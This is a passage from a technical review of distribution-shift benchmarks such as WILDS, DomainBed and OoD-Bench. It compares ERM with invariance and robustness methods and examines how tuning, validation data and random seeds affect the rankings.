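FMoW has the same pattern. In September 2022, model soups led with 47.6% accuracy in the worst region. Kumar and colleagues then reached 49.9% by fine-tuning the large CLIP model with its first layer frozen. A smaller CLIP model with the same procedure scored 40.2%, and an older ResNet-50 scored 35.0%, about the same as the 34.8% ERM baseline. Most of the 15-point improvement over that baseline therefore depends on the larger CLIP model.

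ContextViT also reached 49.9%, using images from the same region as context. Bao and Karaletsos's own fine-tuned CLIP model scored 46.6% without this context, and adding it also raised the scores of two smaller pretrained networks, so the method does seem to help. But the best fine-tuned CLIP model from Kumar and colleagues reached 49.9% without it, and Bao and Karaletsos could not find the settings needed to reproduce that result. On iWildCam, however, their fine-tuned CLIP model was the stronger one, with an accuracy of 81.5% against 78.3% for a comparable model from the team behind model soups. Differences of about three points between teams are as large as many of the gains reported for new methods.

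### The best scores across all ten datasets

The next table gives a lower bound on the best score for each dataset. The scores for the first three datasets come from the work on pretrained networks above. The rest come from LISA or the benchmark's own comparisons, and other developers may have done better.

| Dataset | ERM in the authors' comparisons | Best score is at least | Method and year | What changed from ERM |
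|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 46.0 | FLYP, 2022 | Pretrained model, fine-tuning loss |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 97.5 | ContextViT, 2023 | Unlabelled data for pretraining, network |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 49.9 | CLIP with first layer frozen, 2022; ContextViT, 2023 | Pretrained model, and optimizer or network |
| CivilComments | 69.2 (balanced labels) | 72.6 | LISA, 2022 | Augmentation |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 54.7 | LISA, 2022 | Augmentation |
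| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 31.9 | LISA, 2022 | Augmentation |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.49 | ERM, 2021 | – |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | 51.2 | ERM, 2021 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 28.3 | ERM, 2021 | – |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 67.9 | ERM, 2021 | – |

Several of the leading methods on the first three datasets use ERM's objective, the ordinary average loss, and none is an invariance method or Group DRO. Kumar and colleagues minimized that loss, as did Bao and Karaletsos when they fine-tuned ContextViT on FMoW, and model soups averages models fine-tuned in the ordinary way. FLYP changes the loss, but only to match the one from pretraining. A new objective could rank first while most entries used the default networks, as Fish did on several datasets, but that lead did not last on these three once developers changed the network.

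The improvements are also uneven. On the three image datasets at the top, the best scores are about 14 to 16 points above ERM's. On the text datasets, LISA's lead is 3.4 points on CivilComments and half a point on Amazon. The text tasks may be harder to improve on, since Sagawa and colleagues found little gain there even with correct labels for the extra data. Fewer people may also have tried, because recent work has concentrated on a few image datasets.

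### Few entries cover many datasets

In the benchmark's own comparisons, only ERM and Group DRO have scores on all ten datasets. Yao and colleagues tested LISA on five. Goyal and colleagues used two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, for their tests under distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues used FMoW and Camelyon17, and Bao and Karaletsos used iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17.

One reason is computing time. The WILDS website estimates that one ERM run on each dataset takes about 67 hours in total on a single graphics processor of that time. Three seeds would take about 200 hours, before any tuning. Camelyon17 is attractive for testing ideas because it needs only two hours per run, but the website advises against using it alone for this because its scores vary so much between seeds. Another reason is that CLIP takes only images and text, so methods built on it do not extend to the molecules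 in OGB-MolPCBA.

Work from 2025 and 2026 is just as narrow. *StarFT* (2025) reports better scores on iWildCam and FMoW from a fine-tuning method meant to stop CLIP from learning misleading features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses the same two datasets and reports the best OOD scores among the fine-tuning methods it compares, although on FMoW a simple penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights did equally well. The paper's comparison uses the smaller CLIP model, so it ranks fine-tuning methods on one network and does not affect the records set with larger ones.

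*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) also tests on iWildCam and FMoW, but it reports overall accuracy instead of macro F1 and worst-region accuracy. It describes the FMoW test images as coming from 17 countries absent from training, whereas the official test images come from later years but the same regions. Its scores therefore can't be compared with the leaderboard's, even though the datasets have the same names.

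None of these recent results clearly replaces the leading scores from 2022 and 2023. Researchers still use WILDS, but mainly to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP, and they publish their results in papers whether or not they submit them to the leaderboard.

The WILDS leaderboard may be out of date, so its top entry may not be the best published result. The website still describes the project as "under active development", but Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, checked the code in April 2025 and recorded the last change as 26 January 2024. The maintainers could update the leaderboard without changing that code, so the date does not prove that they have stopped accepting entries.

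### Unreported failures and public test labels

A developer whose method loses to ERM has little reason to submit it. This makes the leaderboard's top entries look better than they are, especially on a noisy dataset. Suppose 20 teams each try a method that has no effect on Camelyon17. ERM's scores there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs in the first comparison, so an average over three seeds has a standard error of 3.7. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 averages can be expected to beat ERM's true average by about seven points by chance. With ten seeds each, the expected lead is still almost four points. If only the best team submits, readers see its apparently successful method but not the other 19 results.

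Chance of this kind can't explain the rise from 70% to above 95% on Camelyon17, which many pretrained networks reproduce, but it could easily explain the order of two methods a few points apart. It also makes missing entries hard to interpret. If CORAL has no score on a dataset, perhaps nobody tried it, or someone did and got a poor result. The leaderboard is therefore a poor source for learning where a method fails. The comparisons by Koh, Sagawa and their colleagues are better for this because they include poor results too.

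Another weakness is that developers have access to the test labels. The WILDS software downloads them with the rest of the data and lets developers compute test scores on their own computers, so the rule against using the test set for model selection relies on trust. Developers can also break the rule without meaning to, for example by dropping an idea after a poor test score or by building on published methods because they did well on the same test set. The risk is greatest for Camelyon17, which has a single test hospital. Koh and colleagues warned in the original paper that a method could come to suit that hospital's slides without working better at other hospitals.

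## Re-runs and audits: how tuning, validation data and chance change the order

A method's rank on a dataset depends partly on how thoroughly it and its rivals were tuned, which data were used to choose the settings, and the random seeds. Several teams have measured these effects by retraining the same methods under other conditions. The effects are often as large as the gaps between methods on WILDS, although a few gaps are too large to be explained this way.

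### A better-tuned baseline on FMoW

In 2021 Fish was ahead of ERM on FMoW, with 34.6% accuracy in the worst region against 32.3%. Irie and colleagues closed this gap by tuning ERM. Using the official code, they first changed only the batch size, the number of images the network processes per step. Then they tripled the learning rate and tested the model on validation data more often.

| Method and settings | Accuracy, all test images | Worst-region accuracy |
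|---|---|---|
| ERM, batches of 64 (default) | 51.9 | 31.4 ± 0.9 |
| ERM, batches of 32 | 52.5 | 33.6 ± 1.6 |
| ERM, batches of 20 | 52.5 | 34.4 ± 0.3 |
| ERM, batches of 20, higher learning rate, more frequent tests | 55.6 | 34.8 ± 1.5 |
| Fish | 51.8 | 34.6 ± 0.2 |

Smaller batches alone added 3.0 points, more than the 2.3-point gap between the best and worst of the four methods that Koh and colleagues compared on this dataset. Over all test images, the retuned ERM was 3.8 points more accurate than Fish. But Irie and colleagues took the Fish score from the leaderboard and did not retune Fish, which might also gain from smaller batches. Their result removes the evidence that Fish beats ERM on FMoW but does not prove that gradient matching has no benefit.

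During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score. The official code computes that score only after each full pass over the training data. On iWildCam, computing it every 1,000 steps instead raised the best validation accuracy from 64.7% to 66.6% and the best macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3.

The metric used to choose a checkpoint also matters. Within the same training runs, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had a macro F1 of 36.6, while the one with the best macro F1 reached 38.3, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Two teams could report macro F1 scores 1.7 points apart for the same method, a gap nearly as large as CORAL's 1.8-point lead over ERM on the iWildCam test set.

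Irie and colleagues also warn that gains on validation data may not carry over to the test set. On iWildCam, the 2.5-point difference in accuracy disappeared at the test cameras, where the two checkpoints scored 68.6% and 69.0%. With default settings on FMoW, their run beat the official one on validation data (50.2% against 48.9% in the worst region) but scored lower on test data (31.4% against 32.3%). This example is weaker, because differences of this size are common between sets of three seeds. As they improved the settings, validation and test scores on FMoW rose together, so the validation set was a useful guide for tuning ERM on that dataset.

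### Equal tuning for every method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) had already compared methods under equal tuning on a larger scale. They introduced DomainBed and used it to train ERM and eight other methods on seven image datasets. Every method got 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain, with the same network and augmentation. Because a method can also win through a lucky search, they repeated the whole study three times with new settings, seeds and data splits. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

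They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 combinations:

- **Training domains:** choose the model with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Left-out domain:** train several models, each without one of the training domains, and choose the settings that work best on the missing domains. Then train again on all of them.
- **Test domain:** choose with labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it indicates how much a better choice of settings could gain.

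The table shows accuracy for ERM and five of the other methods. MMD, like CORAL, penalizes differences between the domains' feature distributions. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label in a way that varies between domains.

| Method | Average of seven datasets: training domains | Left-out domain | Test domain | Colored MNIST: training domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
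|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 29.9 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 58.3 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 32.2 | 61.2 |

No method's average was more than one point above ERM's under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best earlier published result on all four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list one. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four image styles, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. They attribute these results to the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning, and add that older methods might improve with the same changes.

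The averages hide some large differences on single datasets. On DomainNet, Group DRO was at least 7.5 points behind ERM under all three rules, and repeating the study changed either score by only a few tenths of a point. DANN was 1.3 points ahead of ERM on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, but 2.1 points behind on Office-Home. With equal tuning, no method consistently beat ERM, but the rankings still differed across datasets.

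On Colored MNIST, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points when its settings were chosen using the test domain, but only matched ERM when they were chosen using the training domains. Some IRM settings evidently work, but they cannot be found using validation data in which colour predicts the label as it does in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings.

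*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites the Colored MNIST result as a reason not to select models with test data, which a hospital would not have in advance. Some of its experiments instead use validation data in which the spurious correlation is weaker than in training but has shifted less than in the test set. Researchers can easily arrange this when they create the correlation themselves, but with natural data they rarely know where a validation hospital lies between the training and test hospitals.

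### The dispute over validation data

In DomainBed, choosing settings with the training domains worked better than choosing them with a left-out domain. ERM averaged 67.0% when the training domains were used and 63.8% when a left-out domain was used. Koh and colleagues found the opposite tendency on WILDS when they compared in-distribution (ID) with OOD validation data for ERM on six datasets. Using OOD data raised test scores by 4.5 points on Camelyon17, 1.2 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, and made no difference on PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150.

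The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points in DomainBed, and ERM's average over the other six datasets differs by only 0.8 points. On WILDS, the three gains are no larger than typical differences between random seeds, although all three favour OOD data.

Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may matter. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, while DomainBed datasets have a few that can be very different from each other. In iWildCam, the 32 validation cameras are a random sample from the same pool as the 48 test cameras, so settings that work on the validation cameras will probably work on the test cameras. If the domains are photos, cartoons, sketches and paintings, the best settings for sketches may not suit paintings.

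They also note that the procedures differ. In DomainBed, leaving out a domain removes it from the training data, so the rule picks settings for models trained on fewer domains than the final one. WILDS avoids this problem by having separate validation domains. *OoD-Bench* (2021), which includes Camelyon17, also uses a separate OOD validation set. It explains that when there are only two training domains, leaving one out removes a large part of the training data, and that training a model for every domain left out takes more computation.

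The number of domains does not explain the result on Camelyon17, which showed the largest gain with only one validation hospital. A separate validation domain is also least reliable on this dataset. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the validation hospital is an easier case. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across seeds was 3.1 points at the validation hospital and 6.4 at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues conclude that some of their models do well at both the training and test hospitals, but that the training and validation data alone are not enough to identify those models reliably.

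*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) tested ten methods, including ERM, on three tabular datasets, two about the power use of cargo ships and one about weather. Tuning followed DomainBed, and no method clearly beat ERM. Kolesnikov concludes that a good OOD validation score does not ensure a good OOD test score, but the results are mixed. On the simulated ship data and the weather data, the method with the lowest validation error also had the lowest test error, although two methods tied on validation on the simulated ship data. On the real ship data, the method with the lowest validation error came sixth on the test, but test errors varied so much between repeats that the order is uncertain.

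A more serious problem in Kolesnikov's results is that methods with similar validation scores can have very different test scores. IB-ERM adds a penalty to ERM that limits how much information the features carry. On the simulated ship data, its error was 2% higher than ERM's in validation and 19% higher in the test.

A developer with only one training domain has no second domain to hold out for validation. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) proposes altering validation images to imitate a shift. It reports that validating on the altered images leads to better choices among six methods than validating on unaltered ones.

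Under subpopulation shift, the main question is whether the developer may use group labels in validation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) counts choosing a model by worst-group accuracy as using privileged information, at least for methods that claim not to need group labels. By that standard, even the ERM score on CivilComments depends on privileged information, because Koh and colleagues chose the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy.

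### Chance on Camelyon17

A standard deviation describes how much single runs differ. An average over $n$ runs is more precise, and its uncertainty, the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Koh and colleagues used ten seeds on Camelyon17, which gives the following standard errors:

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
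| Group DRO | 68.4 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| IRM | 64.2 | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| CORAL | 59.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

The gap between two averages is less certain than either of them. For ERM and Group DRO, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.3^2} \approx 3.1 .$$

The measured gap is 1.9 points, or 0.6 standard errors. Researchers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they rule out chance, so this comparison does not establish which method is better. Even if ERM's true lead were exactly 1.9 points, Group DRO would come out ahead in about 27% of repeated comparisons with ten seeds per method. Reducing the standard error to half of that lead would take more than 100 seeds per method.

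CORAL is 10.8 points behind ERM (3.4 standard errors) and 8.9 behind Group DRO (2.7 standard errors). IRM is 1.9 standard errors below ERM and 1.3 above CORAL. Comparing four methods means testing six pairs, which makes a false difference more likely, so a stricter limit of about three standard errors is sensible. Only ERM's lead over CORAL exceeds it. With the same standard deviations but only three seeds, as on most WILDS datasets, even that gap would have been less than two standard errors.

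Differences between seeds show how much results vary after retraining the same models and testing them at the same hospital, but not what the results would be at another hospital. ERM's lead over CORAL at the test hospital is probably real, but CORAL was slightly ahead at the validation hospital, so the lead is weak evidence that ERM is better across hospitals in general.

### Re-evaluations in 2026

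MMDG-Bench applies DomainBed's approach to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets. They tried each method's default settings and ten random combinations of settings, chose among them using held-out data from the training domains, and averaged the final scores over three seeds.

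The table shows accuracy for ERM and two of the specialized methods. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from another. MBCD hides some inputs during training and learns from a running average of its own weights.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
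| Motor faults at new speeds (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment in new video collections (video, sound and text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 |

MBCD is the best of the nine methods on the kitchen videos and the worst on motor faults. Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults, where MOOSA leads ERM by 8.3 points, or for the kitchen videos, where MBCD leads it by 5.1.

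However, the kitchen result depends on the network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers, MBCD's lead on the kitchen data shrank to 0.7 points. MOOSA, which had beaten ERM on both action datasets, did worse than ERM on both. They did not repeat the motor-fault test with transformers, so it is unclear whether the largest gain also depends on the network.

They also examined the role of chance on the videos of humans, animals and cartoon figures. MOOSA's lead over ERM there is about 1.7 standard errors, which is not conclusive by itself. But MOOSA and another method, SimMMDG, took the first two places with every seed. If all nine methods were equally good, the same two would lead with all three seeds only about once in 1,300 times. The methods in the middle often changed places. Each method kept the same settings across seeds, though, so a lucky settings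 search could also produce a consistent lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz guarded against this by also repeating the search.

Dong and colleagues argue that limited tuning cannot explain the small gains, because it handicaps every method equally. I doubt the handicap is quite equal, since specialized methods have extra settings and ten random trials cover those less thoroughly. Including each method's default settings reduces ERM's resulting advantage but may not remove it.

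Comparing scores from separate papers can exaggerate progress much more. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera photos, the published scores are 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) retrained both methods and reported 49.0% for ERM and 50.3% for IB-ERM. IB-ERM's lead shrank from 10.3 points to 1.3, and on Office-Home IB-ERM scored 1.5 points below ERM. The researchers were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune either of these well, yet ERM's score on Terra Incognita still rose.

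Similar problems affect work on motion sensors. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes HAROOD, a benchmark modelled on DomainBed, on which performance can vary substantially with the network and the evaluation setting. It also describes ERM++, which improves ERM by training the classifier first, controlling the fine-tuning and averaging the network's weights. A method that beats plain ERM by a few points may not beat ERM++.

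### Which differences are too large for chance and tuning

The calculation for Camelyon17 can be repeated for every WILDS dataset. The table compares ERM with the best other method in the original comparison. A positive lead means the other method scored higher.

| Dataset | Best other method | Lead over ERM | Standard error of the lead | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Group DRO | +14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
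| iWildCam | CORAL | +1.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| PovertyMap | CORAL | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | Group DRO | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| FMoW | CORAL | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RxRx1 | CORAL | −1.5 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Camelyon17 | Group DRO | −1.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Py150 | CORAL and Group DRO | −2.0 | 0.1 | over 10 |
| GlobalWheat | Group DRO | −3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Group DRO | −4.8 | 0.4 | over 10 |

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so about three standard errors is again a reasonable minimum for the gap between two methods. The gap between ERM and its closest rival is that large on only four of the ten datasets. Group DRO beats ERM on CivilComments, and ERM beats every other method on RxRx1, Py150 and OGB-MolPCBA. On the other six, chance could have decided whether ERM or its closest rival came first. For example, CORAL's first place on iWildCam and second place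 on FMoW don't need to be explained by properties of the data.

Better tuning could still overturn some of the four clear results. ERM's leads on RxRx1 and Py150 are smaller than the 3.0-point gain from smaller batches on FMoW, and Koh and colleagues chose the learning rates to suit ERM. Tuning is less likely to close the 4.8-point gap on OGB-MolPCBA. It is also unlikely to bring IRM level with ERM on RxRx1, where IRM was more than 20 points behind.

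Group DRO's advantage over ERM on CivilComments is too large to be due to chance, and it also appears in the validation data, where worst-group accuracy was 67.7% for Group DRO and 50.5% for ERM. Idrissi and colleagues found that selecting models by the wrong metric can lower worst-group accuracy this much under subpopulation shift, but Koh and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy for both methods. Balancing the labels accounts for nearly all of the gain, so the result supports balanced over unbalanced training on CivilComments, but not Group DRO over simple balancing.

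Group DRO beat ERM by 14 points on CivilComments, where the test groups appear in training, but trailed it by at least 7.5 points on DomainNet, where the test domain is new and both methods had the same number of tuning trials. Neither seeds nor unequal tuning can explain this reversal between the two benchmarks. Group DRO's guarantee covers only groups that appear in training.

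## Controlled experiments that vary the type of shift

Group DRO outperformed ERM on CivilComments but did worse than ERM on DomainNet. The type of shift may explain this, but the two datasets also differ in data type (text versus images), networks, labels and evaluation metrics. A cleaner test uses the same images throughout and changes only which of them go into the training set.

### Three shifts built from two attributes

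In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. They described each image by its label, such as tumour or normal, and by one other attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as the hospital. They varied the type of shift by choosing how often each combination appeared in the training data.

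Under spurious correlation, the attribute predicts the label in training but not at test time. On Camelyon17, images with one label come only from three of the five hospitals and images with the other label only from the remaining two, apart from $N$ extra images that break the pattern. At least one such image is necessary, because otherwise recognizing tumours would be indistinguishable from recognizing hospitals in the data. On iWildCam, Wiles and colleagues pair each species with the camera that photographed it most often.

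Under scarce data, the training set has only $N$ images from certain hospitals or cameras and all available images from the others. Setting $N$ to zero gives the third shift, unseen values. This is the official split for the two WILDS datasets, which test on hospitals or cameras missing from training. The other four datasets show simple shapes or toys, and the second attribute is usually colour.

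The baseline is a ResNet without pretraining that samples rare combinations more often, so a method has to beat more than plain ERM. These were the winners across the six datasets:

| Shift | Best overall | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | ImageNet pretraining, standard augmentation |
| Scarce data | ImageNet pretraining | CycleGAN, standard augmentation, most invariance methods |
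| Unseen values | ImageNet pretraining, standard augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other augmentations |

Standard augmentation randomly crops images and changes their colours, while CycleGAN uses a generative model that learns how to alter them. The model learns to redraw a slide from one hospital in the style of another without changing the label. The classifier then trains on slides redrawn in randomly chosen hospital styles, so style no longer predicts the label. This works well when every hospital appears in training. If the test hospital is missing, the generative model has no slides from which to learn its style, which may be why CycleGAN helped less in the experiments with unseen values.

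The overall results depend heavily on the four simpler datasets. When the shift was to unseen values, pretraining was best on those four, but augmentation or DANN was best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, the best was a vision transformer or a multilayer perceptron, a small network that treats the photo as one long list of pixel values. These results all come from the same type of shift, so the type of shift cannot be the only reason rankings differ between datasets.

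The iWildCam result is hard to reconcile with the public leaderboard, where large pretrained networks lead. Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy instead of macro F1, and a network can achieve high accuracy by recognizing only the common classes. They also pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the strongest leaderboard entry started from CLIP. Their result is therefore weak evidence against using pretraining to recognize rare species.

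DANN succeeded on Camelyon17 in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues but failed there in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Label shift could explain the difference. Sagawa and colleagues used DANN to match labelled and unlabelled patches with very different shares of tumour, while Wiles and colleagues used it to match the training hospitals, which have similar label frequencies. The two studies also used different networks and augmentation, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of label shift.

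With less training data, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still did well. Adding wrong labels had little effect on the ranking of the methods. On dSprites, a dataset of coloured shapes, every method was almost perfect at predicting the colour of shapes that were missing from training. Predicting the shape of objects in a missing colour was harder, so the difficulty of generalising to unseen values depends on which attribute is the label.

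An ordinary ResNet was tuned over three learning rates, while IRM, CORAL and CycleGAN were each tuned over 12 combinations of settings. The extra tuning favours the specialized methods, yet the invariance methods still rarely did much better than hand-designed augmentation.

### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Most datasets come with a natural shift that nobody designed. In *OoD-Bench*, Nanyang Ye, Kaican Li and colleagues measure two components of it. Let $z$ be the features that do not determine the label, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ in testing. Diversity shift concerns the set $\mathcal{S}$ of feature values that occur in only one of the two, and correlation shift the set $\mathcal{T}$ of values that occur in both:

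$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half of the training photos of cows and camels show grass and half show sand, while the test photos are split evenly between grass and gravel. Sand and gravel each occur in only one set, so the diversity shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5+0.5)=0.5$. If 90% of the animals on grass are cows in training and 10% in testing, the probability of each label given grass changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.5\times 1.6=0.4$.

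In real photos $z$ is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, given the label. They take eight features from this network, estimate their distribution in each set, and use the results to approximate the two integrals. They also ran this method on digits whose colours they controlled. As they made the link between colour and label differ more between training and testing, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0.00 to 0.67. When they instead added a new colour to the test digits, the estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93 and the estimated correlation shift stayed at zero.

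| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita (four wildlife cameras) | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in varied settings) | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA, resampled | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
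| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

Camelyon17 is the only WILDS dataset in the study, and its estimate of 1.07 is poor. The definition does not allow a value that high, and an error of 0.80 is compatible with almost any true value. The estimate of zero for correlation shift is steadier, but it follows partly from the formula. If the slides from two hospitals shared no feature values, the set $\mathcal{T}$ would be empty and the correlation shift would have to be zero, even if a stain were a misleading clue within the training hospitals.

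The procedure also draws every label equally often, which removes label shift before measuring shift, so it would miss much of what changes between cameras in iWildCam. This matters for choosing methods because *RLSbench* (2023), a large study of domain adaptation with changing label proportions, reports that popular methods tend to perform worse when those proportions change.

### Do methods specialize in one kind of shift?

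Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets with mostly diversity shift (Camelyon17, Terra Incognita, PACS and Office-Home) and three with mostly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). They tuned every method as in DomainBed. On each dataset, a method scored +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below and 0 otherwise. The table shows the totals for eight methods.

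| Method | What it does | Diversity shift, four datasets | Correlation shift, three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Mutes the features the network relies on most | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | Reduces reliance on image style | +1 | −2 |
| CORAL | Matches means and covariances | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | Seeks one classifier that is optimal everywhere | −1 | 0 |
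| Group DRO | Trains for the worst group | −1 | +1 |
| VREx | Penalizes differences in loss between domains | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | Hides the domain from a second classifier | −2 | −3 |

No method scores above zero in both columns. However, the correlation between the two totals across all 15 methods is only about −0.1, so a method's result on one kind of shift barely predicts its result on the other. A trade-off between the two kinds of shift would produce a stronger negative correlation.

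The scores also don't reflect the size of the differences. IRM's 30-point lead over ERM on Colored MNIST counts as +1, and so does Group DRO's half-point lead on Camelyon17. Group DRO and VREx are the only methods with a positive total under correlation shift. Their totals are positive only because of Colored MNIST, which is an artificial dataset. No method has a positive total on CelebA and NICO, the two datasets of real photos.

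A small extra test fits the theory better. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set for models trained on ImageNet, and Ye and colleagues estimate that its shift is almost entirely correlation shift. If so, methods suited to diversity shift should do badly there, and they did: ERM reached 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. With only three methods besides ERM, this could be a coincidence. The division between diversity and correlation shift remains in use, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls it particularly useful.

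On Camelyon17, 15 of the 16 methods Ye and colleagues tested scored between 93.5% and 95.5%. CORAL was half a point behind ERM, compared with 10.8 points in Koh and colleagues' results. Both studies used the same hospitals, with the same shift between them. The main differences are that Ye and colleagues started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and used augmentation, and with that setup the large gaps between methods nearly vanish.

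### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

The studies by Wiles, Ye and their colleagues mostly concern images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, include text and medical records, and they concentrate on the worst-performing group. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets, among them a version of CivilComments. They assume that an input $x$ consists of core features, which indicate the label $y$, and attributes $a$, which should not matter. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

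$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot \frac{P(a\mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The core factor stays the same between training and testing, but the attribute factor and the label frequency can change. Suppose 90% of waterbirds appear on water, but only 60% of all birds with a similar outline do. The attribute factor is 1.5, so a water background raises the probability of "waterbird" by half. If waterbirds are as common on land as on water at test time, that increase is a mistake.

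Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic shifts, which largely match those in the other two studies:

| What changes | Yang and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | *OoD-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link between attribute and label | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift |
| Some attribute values are rare in training | Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift (scarce data) | Not counted |
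| Some attribute values are missing from training | Attribute generalization | Unseen data shift | Diversity shift |
| Some labels are rare in training | Class imbalance | – | Removed before measuring |

They list CivilComments under attribute imbalance and class imbalance, but not spurious correlation. By their measure, then, the identities a comment mentions are only weakly related to its toxicity. This helps explain why adding identity information to label balancing improved results so little in the experiments by Koh and colleagues.

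The main results assume that no group labels are available for training or validation, so methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. CRT and DFR train the whole network in the ordinary way, freeze the feature extractor, and fit a new classifier on balanced data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | Group DRO | Reweighting | CRT | DFR |
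|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Both imbalances | 41.7 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments | Both imbalances | 63.2 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
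| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
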